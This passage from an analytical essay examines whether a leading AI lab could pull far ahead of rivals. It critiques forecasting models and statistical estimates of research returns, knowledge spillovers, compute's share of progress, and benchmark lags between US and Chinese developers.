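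In the earlier case, where the labs had separate stocks of knowledge and equal chips, the lead in time stayed constant because the follower sped up only when its own research reached the stage at which the leader had sped up. Public ideas, by contrast, speed up both labs at the same time.

Kokotajlo also conceded that the ability to dominate may depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. In that case the leader needs a 30-unit lead at any pace, and faster progress helps it get there. If public research ran at 100 times the old pace, the original three units would amount to a lead of only 11 days. But the leader's private discoveries would add 11 units a year, and the gap would reach 30 units after 2.4 years. If the follower made private discoveries 80% as fast as the leader, the gap would take 12 years to reach 30 units. The correction weakens the case for a runaway leader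 without refuting it. A leader that relies on public ideas needs either a very long period of fast progress or rivals that discover little themselves.

### One lab's inputs and one stock of software

Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that focuses on building AIs to speed up AI research. OpenBrain's rivals start 3 to 9 months behind. This gap is an assumption, made before any model of competition between labs had produced one.

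The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) forecasts how AI will automate research in a leading AI project. In the first stage, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and continues to improve towards superintelligence.

A reader who had discussed the model with its makers set out its equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forum version of the same announcement. In the notation used here, the central one is:

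dA/dt = A^(1−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput combines coding labour with experiment compute, and neither can easily replace the other. Research taste improves with effective compute, so better algorithms produce better AI researchers. The compute and human labour inputs are forecasts for the leading project alone. The equations have no term for a second lab or for research done elsewhere.

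The leading project benefits from outside research today, and the model takes the recent growth rate of software efficiency as an input. Attributing all of that growth to the leader's own effort overstates the leader's productivity. Suppose the lab does one unit of research a year and uses three units from outside, with λ equal to 1. If only the lab becomes ten times as productive, a model that leaves out outside research predicts ten times the progress. In fact, total research rises from 4 units to 13, which gives 3.25 times the progress. With λ at 0.5, the predicted factor is 3.2 and the true one is 1.8.

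The simpler model would be right if the rest of the field also became ten times as productive and kept sharing as much as before. But then most of the leader's progress would come from ideas its rivals could also use. So the assumption that best supports the forecast of fast progress gives little reason to expect one lab to gain a large private lead.

The model can also describe the opposite case, a lab that learns nothing from others from now on. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles once. If compute stays fixed and only taste improves, then p = 1 + m − β, and progress accelerates when m is above β. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity", and it occurs in 38% of their simulations. Their median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so p is about 0.93 and each doubling of the AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last. If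 two secretive labs had equal, fixed chips and only their taste improved, an existing lead in ideas would widen in 38% of simulations and shrink in the other 62%. At p = 0.93, it would shrink slowly. The full model also includes growth in compute and further automation of coding, which could change these results.

A lead of a given length matters more if the transition is short. With the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance that it takes under three years. If a follower traced the same path six months behind the leader, it would be halfway through a one-year transition when the leader finished, or nine-tenths of the way through a five-year one. Kokotajlo wrote alongside the forecast that he did not expect any company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain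 has in the scenario.

Updates in 2026 changed the forecast dates more than the treatment of competition. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports better modelling and slightly shorter timelines. It defines automated coding as the point when the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Because this definition covers only the leading company, the forecast date does not indicate when the second company will reach the same point.

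Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model progress after AI has automated research, with compute held fixed. According to the AI Futures Project, they rely mainly on trends in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance, and convert improvements into a larger number of parallel AI workers. Their model also tracks a single level of software, with no copying between rivals. Past efficiency gains came from many developers, so attributing the field's progress to one lab is again a problem. Because compute is fixed, the model also excludes rivals catching up by buying more chips. It can estimate how much progress a lab might make in a year, but forecasting the lab's lead also requires an assumption about how much progress its rivals make in that year.

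METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published a simpler model of the same kind. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) took about 15 hours to construct and write up, and combines the Jones equation with a rising share f of research tasks that AI can do:

dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^α C^ζ A^(1−β)

L is human labour and C is compute. Humans work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so each remaining task gets more of their time as f rises. The share f depends on A, but the equation doesn't specify whether A belongs to one lab or the whole field. If the whole field can use A, all labs automate together and none gains an advantage from automation. If A belongs to one lab, the leader may have automated 90% of tasks when its rival has automated 80%. With equal staff, the leader would then have a considerable advantage, with twice as many people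 per remaining task.

### RAND's model of a growing gap

Only one of these forecasting models has explicit equations for a leader and a follower, and it models economies rather than labs. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models two countries or blocs that use AI able to replace all human labour. An economy has a decisive advantage when its lead is self-reinforcing, so that the follower cannot restore the balance within a relevant period.

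The model follows three gaps, each the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Δx is the gap in the quality of technology, the nearest thing to G, the logarithmic lead in ideas. Δz is the gap in how widely the two economies deploy AI, and Δh is the gap in hardware. Once an initial head start has faded, they change as follows:

dΔx/dt = λ_x Δx + b min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ρ Δx + λ_z Δz − q max(Δz − Δh, 0)

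dΔh/dt = μ Δy + λ_h Δh

In the first equation, λ_x describes how a technology gap affects its own growth. It is unrelated to the λ of the Jones equation. The coefficient b measures how much the leader learns by running AI at a larger scale. In the second equation, better technology widens deployment at a rate ρ, and q slows deployment when hardware runs short. In the third, μ is the rate at which the leader turns its income advantage, Δy, into more hardware. During the head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months, each equation also has a term that favours the leader.

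The model has no separate term for the diffusion of ideas, which lowers λ_x, while automated research raises it. In the earlier model of two leaky labs, the gap grew at a rate of about (p − 1)g_L − δ times its size, and λ_x corresponds to that whole expression. A positive λ_x means self-reinforcement outweighs diffusion. If λ_x is 0.5 and nothing else affects the gap, a twofold lead becomes a 168-fold lead in four years. If λ_x is −0.3, the same lead shrinks to 1.2-fold over that period.

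A gap can grow even when λ_x is negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if bρ is greater than λ_x λ_z. In Sytsma's example of a "development flywheel", the decay rates λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2, and the links b and ρ are both 0.9. Diffusion alone would halve the technology gap in three and a half years, but the gap grows because bρ is 0.81 and λ_x λ_z is only 0.04. Better technology leads to more use, which improves the technology faster than the follower can copy it. When hardware is scarce, the leader can instead pull ahead by spending its extra income on hardware.

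Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, half with investment that responds at once and half with investment that responds slowly. About 21% converged. Another 28% diverged without reaching a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, and the leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer at the end. The remaining 51% reached a 100-fold gap. A longer head start hardly changed the share that converged, but when investment responded at once, it raised the share that reached a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%. This is because the model's coefficients determine whether a gap eventually grows, while the head start only sets the gap's initial size.

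The 21% is weak evidence of how likely convergence is, because it depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λ_x. He drew each parameter evenly from a range, which for λ_x was −0.30 to 0.50. About 62.5% of draws were therefore positive, and with his other ranges every positive value produces divergence. Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_x. Roughly 78% of runs with a positive λ_x reached a gap that large, compared with about 5% of the rest.

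Neither end of the range is based on evidence about how ideas move between AI developers. For the lower end, Sytsma starts from the standard assumption, supported by a study of patent renewals, that knowledge from research loses 15% of its value each year, and allows for up to twice that rate. But knowledge can lose value because something better replaces it, even if no rival ever learns it. At −0.30, a follower closes 26% of the gap in a year, compared with 86% at the diffusion rate of 2 used in the earlier examples. If the range ran from −2 to 0.5, only 20% of draws would be positive.

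The upper end starts from an estimate that AI software efficiency doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research quadruples this rate for the leader only, adding 3 × 1.4 a year. He counts half of software progress as relevant to the quality of technology and assumes that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after imitation. That gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5.

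This calculation gives the difference between two growth rates, but the model uses it as the rate at which a gap compounds. The two agree only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead, where Δx is 1. With a twofold initial lead, a steady growth advantage of 0.5 a year produces a 15-fold lead after four years, while setting λ_x to 0.5 produces a 168-fold lead. Accelerating research might justify a self-reinforcing term, but its size would need a separate estimate. The assumption that only the leader automates is also hard to maintain for 20 years. If a rival automated six months later, an advantage of 0.53 a year would have multiplied the leader's technology lead by only 1.3 by then.

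Sytsma also tests what a follower could do once the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines restrictions on the leader's chips and supply chains with measures that slow its research. "Ecosystem containment" limits the spread of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through standards and procurement rules. The table covers runs that would have reached a 100-fold gap by year 20 without these policies. It gives the share of those runs in which the policies prevented this, with the average delay in the remaining runs in brackets.

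| Follower's policy | λ_x positive | λ_x negative |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% (0.9 years) | 67.5% (4.9 years) |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% (1.3 years) | 92.8% (6.9 years) |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% (0.0 years) | 14.5% (0.8 years) |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% (0.1 years) | 19.3% (1.3 years) |

Denial works much better when the leader's advantage comes from deployment and investment, although the right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. Acting early also helps. When λ_x is positive, strong denial that starts early enough prevents a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time.

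The results in the middle column are weak partly because the modelled policies have small effects. Medium denial lowers λ_x by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06. If positive values are spread evenly up to 0.5, these reductions would turn 8% and 12% of them negative, close to the 6.2% and 11.5% of cases in which denial succeeded. A policy that lowered λ_x further would succeed more often.

That matters for labs because a trailing lab cannot impose export controls on a competitor, but it can try to learn faster by hiring the leader's staff, reading the leader's publications or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Faster learning lowers λ_x, as slower research by the leader does, so it could have the same effect on the gap. Sytsma acknowledges that the model does not represent the channels through which technology spreads.

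The parts of the model that concern whole economies apply less well to individual labs. Two labs in one country can buy chips from the same supplier, rent the same data centres and raise money from the same investors, so a lab with lower revenue may still expand. National income also matters less to a lab than the size of its next funding round. A bloc's lead could grow while the labs inside it stay level with each other, because they learn from each other faster than foreign rivals learn from them.

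### How the models treat a lead

| Model | Whose ideas enter | What leaks | Result for a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2019 | Public ideas plus each project's own hoard | Leaks, spying and sales, at no stated rate | Could reach 0.3 to 3 years, enough for dominance |
| Kokotajlo's correction | The same, with 90% of the leader's new ideas public | Public ideas reach everyone at once | Grows slightly in ideas, shrinks in time |
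| AI Futures Project | One stock, driven by the leading project's inputs | No term | None |
| Davidson and Houlden | One stock, with fixed compute | No term | None |
| METR | One stock, with no label for the lab | No term | None |
| Sytsma | Gaps between two economies | Diffusion, netted against self-reinforcement in λ_x | Shrinks in 21% of runs, grows in 79% |

Kokotajlo's correction and RAND's model each include a guess at how much of a leader's progress stays private. Kokotajlo's figure is a tenth of new ideas, and RAND's is a quarter of the speed-up. Suppose automated research makes software progress four times as fast, which adds 4.2 to a growth rate of 1.4 a year. The leader's lead in ideas then grows 2.3-fold in two years if a tenth of that extra progress stays private, and 8-fold if a quarter does. Neither fraction is based on a measurement of what labs learn from one another.

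## Statistical estimates from developers' inputs and models

Measuring how much labs learn from one another would require data on what each lab knows, which no lab publishes. Researchers have instead used figures that outsiders can find or guess. Some of these figures cover research inputs, such as staff, wages and chips. Others cover the finished models, mainly their benchmark scores and training compute.

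### Hiring and chips at four labs

Whitfill and Wu gave each firm its own idea stock, A_i, with no term for ideas from elsewhere. Their aim was to find out how easily research labour and experimental compute can replace each other, not to test this assumption. The answer affects how far a lab with fixed chips can speed up by running more AI researchers.

Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, labs can switch fairly easily between people and chips. If it is below 1, a shortage of either holds research back. They assume that each lab buys the cheapest mix that meets its research target, which leads to an equation they can fit to data:

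ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/v)

Here K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and v is the price of compute. A_i does not appear because, in the model, better ideas make every mix of people and chips more productive by the same proportion, so the cheapest mix stays the same. The estimate of σ would be the same if all the labs shared one stock. The study therefore models named labs as having private stocks but provides no evidence that the stocks are private.

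The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. The regressions use 27 firm-years, although these dates add up to only 25. Headcounts come from a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Some wages come from financial statements, and the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. To estimate research compute, Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every firm in every year.

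With these data, σ is estimated at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). Their alternative model assumes that experiments have to grow along with a lab's largest models. To estimate it, they add training compute to the regression, and σ falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, no amount of extra thinking can make up for a missing experiment.

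The fixed ratio of 1:3 weakens the −0.10 estimate most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every lab can always run the same number of frontier-scale experiments, so one of the two inputs never varies. The regression then only tests whether labs with the same training compute hire fewer people when wages rise relative to the price of chips, and they hardly do. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed a lot.

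There is reason to doubt the ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of 9:1 for the same firm and year. The two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio's level would not matter if the ratio stayed constant, but with a 27-fold disagreement there is little reason to be confident that it did.

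The higher estimate is not secure either. It is 2.30 for DeepMind alone, 1.49 for the years since 2020, and 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the others. Both also co-wrote the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings inconclusive.

Both main regressions include firm fixed effects (a separate constant for each firm), which absorb any difference between firms that lasts throughout the period. For instance, if DeepMind has always used more compute per employee than OpenAI, this does not distort the estimate of σ.

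Lab fixed effects control only for differences between labs that stay constant over time. Suppose one lab discovered in 2021 how to predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and kept the method secret. It would need less compute per researcher from then on, and the regression's estimates of the effects of wages and chip prices would wrongly include that change. A discovery that reached all four labs in the same year would cause the same problem, because the regressions have no separate constant for each year.

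Adding a spillover term would not solve this, because the dataset does not measure A_i. To estimate how much labs gain from each other, researchers would need yearly data on each lab's algorithmic efficiency, its research effort, and its rivals' research effort.

### Returns to research from papers and from OpenAI's budget

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates of the returns to research, r, with Epoch AI. Their first method compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of published research in each of three subfields of AI. They describe their input as the number of papers, but Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of people who wrote them.

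Tadepalli lists an r of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, and an r of 1.26 for computer vision, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, the range is 0.38 to 2.71.

The ranges are wide partly because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, and had to assume that progress was steady. Such data constrain the ratio λ/β better than they constrain λ or β separately. Chan and colleagues average the three subfields and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Doubling the number of researchers would then make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas a penalty for working in parallel would make it less than twice as fast.

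The separate values of λ and β matter for a lab's lead under automated research, because p equals 1 + λ − β. The averages give a p of 1.39. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, p would be 1.28. Using the averages, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. With a λ of 1, reaching that speed would take nearly two years.

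Paper counts leave out research that labs do not publish. If unpublished research has grown faster than published research, total effort has grown faster than the counts, and the true r is lower than estimated.

They also leave out ideas from neighbouring subfields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a shortcut that lets information skip layers of a neural network. Language models commonly use it, but much of the work behind it came from computer vision. Chan and colleagues point out that such omissions bias r only if the neighbouring subfield's workforce grew at a different rate from the counted workforce.

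Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's own inputs since it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If software improves at a steady rate, the Jones equation implies that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of research effort. So r is simply the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of effort:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

These are annual logarithmic growth rates. Software efficiency grows by 1.1 (a tripling), compute by 1.3 (a 3.7-fold rise) and staff by 0.85 (a 2.3-fold rise). The weight of 0.67 is compute's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives a share of 0.59. Adjusting for research staff, equity and other research spending raises the share to about 0.75, and Ho and Whitfill took the average of the two estimates. The choice hardly affects r,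 which is 0.99 with a share of 0.59 and 0.93 with a share of 0.75.

An r of 0.96 applies to a lab whose staff and chips both grow. If AI systems supply the labour while the number of chips stays fixed, only the labour part of research effort grows. In a fixed-weight mixture of the two, the effective return falls to a third of that, about 0.32. This figure does depend on the compute share, and ranges from 0.23 to 0.40. The same correction also brings the estimates from paper counts below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.89 to about 0.62.

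This correction is right only if labour and compute combine in that way. If σ were 2.58, AI labour could eventually replace experiments and the full 0.96 would apply, although even that is slightly too low for acceleration. If σ were zero, research effort would reach a ceiling. The disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two models therefore affects every estimate of r applied to a lab with fixed chips.

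Other researchers get similar ratios from slightly different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues get an r of 1 by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also list estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1. Tadepalli gets 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86, but his model leaves out compute for experiments. If he used OpenAI's combined growth in staff and compute instead, his ratio would be 0.80.

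Nearly all these ratios divide the progress of many developers by the inputs of one or a few, which is the same mismatch as in the forecasting models. For example, one of the efficiency estimates that Tadepalli uses comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, whereas the staff figures are for leading labs.

### How outside research changes the estimate

Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI's inputs leave out research done elsewhere, including academic work, which often inspires OpenAI's. They think this omission probably makes the estimate of r too low, because staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI labs.

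An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of OpenAI's effective research input came from outside and grew by 0.3 a year, or about 35%. Total input would then have grown by 0.73 a year instead of 1.15, and r would be about 1.5. If only a tenth came from outside, r would be 1.03.

A higher r does not necessarily make it easier for one lab to pull ahead. The estimate of 1.5 is the return to all the research that OpenAI draws on, including research done elsewhere. The return to a lab that automates alone depends on whether it can replace the research it used to get from others. If outside research adds to the lab's own, a large enough automated workforce makes the outside contribution unimportant, and the lab gets the full 1.5. If the two combine in a fixed-weight mixture, each with a weight of one half, the lab's own effort has a return of only 0.76.

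| Treatment of outside research | Return to the lab's own effort | The same with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Adds to the lab's own research, which comes to dwarf it | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Combines with it in a fixed-weight mixture | 0.76 | 0.25 |

In the bottom row, allowing for spillovers makes a lone lab look weaker. This is true whenever outside research is growing, because part of the lab's past progress then came from that growth.

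The difference is large enough to affect a recent calibration. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With an r of 1, they find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, which implies a productivity gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. The threshold would fall to 10%, close to the reported gain, with an r of 1.5, and rise to 20% with an r of 0.76.

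They also ask AI companies for better data. The biggest gaps they name are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside labs, how labs divide research spending between people, data and compute, and how much AI contributes to research. They don't include where a lab's ideas come from, which a lab could estimate by reviewing the changes made for a new model and noting which ones started with a paper from outside the lab.

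### Whether outside ideas work at frontier scale

Ho and Whitfill offer an argument against their own correction. Ideas from outside the major AI companies may be much less useful to those companies, because it is unclear whether the ideas will work with as much compute as frontier models use.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured what past innovations contribute by training models with and without them, and by comparing how different designs improve as compute grows. It accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 that developers get at any scale.

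These results support part of the argument. A university group with few chips can't easily tell which of its ideas would work well in a very large model, and may drop some that would. But an idea that only helps at scale can still be public. Chan and colleagues give the transformer as an example of an innovation that brings large gains at high compute and small ones at low compute. Most language models use this design, which its inventors at Google published in 2017. A lab can take such an idea from a paper and pay for the large test itself. The lab then knows the result of the test, which others don't. Outside research would still contribute something, though less than its volume suggests.

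Scale dependence also means that developers of different sizes benefit unequally from the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report the study's estimates as a 2.5-fold gain per year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. After three years at those rates, a frontier developer's efficiency would rise 15.6-fold and a small developer's 3.4-fold, even if neither kept any secrets. Someone comparing large and small developers could easily mistake this gap for an effect of private knowledge.

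### Splitting benchmark scores into shared and private progress

Three MIT researchers, Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson, work from finished models. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted this equation:

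ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + b log₁₀(c) + T + D + e

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and c is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for scores leveling off near 0% and 100%. T is a constant for each of three release periods and represents progress shared by all developers. D is a constant for each developer and represents its "secret sauce". The remainder, e, is specific to each model.

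The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Dividing another effect by b converts it to powers of ten of compute. T is 0.69 higher in the last period than in the first, so to match a given score, a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) as one in late 2024.

Mertens and his co-authors also calculate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. They use a Shapley decomposition, which averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors to the equation. Compute explains 32% of the variation and the developer 14%. The release period accounts for about 7%, and the other 47% is specific to individual models. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explains 45%.

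Shared progress may be important even though it explains only 7% of the variation, because a factor can explain much of the variation only if it varies a lot within the sample. Models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as models at the 5th, while the period effect has just three possible values.

### What the developer effects measure

The study gives each developer's efficiency relative to a group of small developers. The rough 95% ranges below are based on its standard errors and ignore any uncertainty in b.

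| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 times | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 times | 37 to 99 |
| xAI | 13 times | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 times | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 times | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 times | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | 0.6 to 8 |

The ranges for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that they provide almost no information about those labs' private knowledge. If the central estimates were right, OpenAI would be about 1.7 times as efficient as Google, a lead of six months when efficiency triples each year. But the data fit a much larger lead or no lead equally well.

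Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest and most precisely estimated effects, but these are hard to interpret as research knowledge. The estimates imply that Microsoft's software was nearly six times as efficient as OpenAI's, a lead of about 1.6 years, at a time when OpenAI had the stronger models. This may be partly because Mertens and his co-authors include teacher models in the "secret sauce". When a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the equation includes only the small model's compute, so the benefit of the larger model is counted as part of the developer's effect.

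Most of the data come from a public leaderboard, where 770 entries derive from only 211 base models. Many small developers in the comparison group therefore start with technology that somebody else built and released. The study assigns each adapted model the compute that went into the original. These developers' results overstate what they could do alone, so the table may understate how much more the large developers know.

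Models from the same company also differ a great deal. After adjustment for developer and release period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency matches one at the 10th percentile that uses 41 times as much compute. The largest gap between any two major developers is smaller, at 27-fold. If every model used everything its developer knew, models from one company should be more alike. Some of the spread comes from models built for special purposes and from errors in the compute figures, but some may come from private knowledge that a lab gained during the period.

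A single constant per developer cannot capture such gains, and the study has too few models per company to estimate a separate one for each period. Leaving them out can also make compute look more important than it is. Suppose a lab uses ten times as much compute each year and its private ideas triple its efficiency in the same time. Its models improve as if compute had risen 30-fold. If other labs expand on a different schedule, the period constants will not account for the private gains, and the equation will attribute the whole improvement to the tenfold rise in compute, overstating b by nearly half.

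### How much of the shared gain was really shared

The period constants have the opposite weakness. If several labs discover the same trick within a few months and none publishes it, the equation counts the gain as shared progress. But each lab had to make the discovery itself, and one that had waited for the others would have fallen behind. The 7.5-fold gain is therefore an upper limit on what labs learned from each other and from public research, at least for ideas that reached every lab at about the same time.

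The size of the gain also varies with the sample. The study's coefficients imply a gain of only 2.2-fold among the ten major developers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. The gain is 51-fold for the larger half of those developers' models and 1.7-fold for the smaller half. One would expect a much bigger gain for large models if most innovations help mainly at large scale, but each half contains only 61 models. On a test of difficult mathematics, the gain in the full sample is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

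The timing is also odd, because shared efficiency was already 7.8 times its starting level in the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and did not rise after that. Labs may have started sharing less of their knowledge, but a change in the mix of models on the leaderboard could produce the same pattern.

### Compute at the frontier

In the study's best-known result, Mertens and his co-authors estimate that compute accounts for 80–90% of the performance of the top-scoring models. They conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to chips. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary from their own research group, describes this share as "explained by scale alone".

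The figure comes from comparing the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Higher compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the switch from Meta to OpenAI 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. The 0.3 is the difference between the two companies' constants, which are fixed over time, so it does not measure how much either company's private knowledge grew.

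Llama 2 70B is a poor starting point because OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023, before Meta released Llama 2. Compute rose about 5,000-fold between the two models in the comparison, which were released 19 months apart. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year, which comes to roughly 9- to 13-fold over that period. In the equation, a tenfold rise in compute adds about 0.8 to the log-odds, slightly more than the 0.7 from shared progress. If the comparison started from a frontier model, compute might therefore explain much less of the improvement.

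OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and for large closed models the study relies on estimates from lifearchitect.ai. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, compute would have added 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the model-specific term would have subtracted only 0.5. GPT-4.5 looks inefficient in the study, but it may have used less compute than estimated.

The same applies to the closed labs in the table. If the estimates for OpenAI's models were all three times too high, its efficiency would be about 30 times that of small developers instead of 10 times.

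Mertens and his co-authors repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose figures came from the website. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model of the last period. Compute is still the largest factor, but its contribution drops from 2.9 to 1.5, about twice that of shared progress. (The total they print for this comparison, 2.5, looks like an error, because the two scores are only 1.8 apart in log-odds.)

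Private technology seems to matter more for models below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and the study attributes about as much of this to secret sauce as to shared progress. But this comparison starts with a Google model and ends with an Nvidia one, so the secret-sauce part is again the difference between two companies' constants, and Nvidia's is the highest in the sample.

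Even an accurate share for compute would describe a period when people did the research and chips were the fastest-growing input. In the equation, a threefold gain in efficiency counts the same as a threefold gain in compute, so the shares depend on which grew more. If automated research made one lab's software 1,000 times as efficient while its compute only doubled, the same method would attribute about nine-tenths of the lab's progress to software.

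The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data do not include the compute they use to do so. When Mertens and his co-authors add these models, compute remains the main driver but explains less of the progress at the frontier. OpenAI's o1 is among the ten, so the sample omits one of the clearest cases of a lab introducing a new training method without publishing the details.

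The data end in March 2025, when AI systems still did little of the labs' own work. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026.

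## Capability gaps between labs over time

Benchmark scores from different dates can show whether the gap between labs is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights) trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

A lag on the index reflects chips as well as ideas, so a lab can be months behind while knowing everything the leader knows.

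### How to compute a lag

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the model of test-taking behind the index. Each AI model m has a single capability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope s_b, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_b (C_m − D_b)))

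Epoch AI's index comes from a statistical fit to all the observed scores at once, so it can compare two models even if they were given different tests. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Epoch finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

The lag on a given day is the time since the closed frontier passed the score of the best open model available. For example, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its first day. The lag then grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model.

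For its main estimate, Epoch recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. This gives an average lag of four months. The rule is more lenient than requiring a higher score outright, which would give an average of six months. A third method divides the average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) by a rate of 14 points a year, which gives almost seven months. The main estimate is therefore near the low end of what the same data support.

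### The gaps in 2026

The table gives Epoch's May 2026 scores for leading models from seven developers. The last column converts each model's distance from the top score into months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Model | Released in 2026 | ECI score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 2.7 |
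| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | 20 April | 150.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 | 8.1 |

The four US companies were within four months of each other, and the error ranges of their scores overlapped. First place had also switched between OpenAI and Google four times from November 2025 to March 2026.

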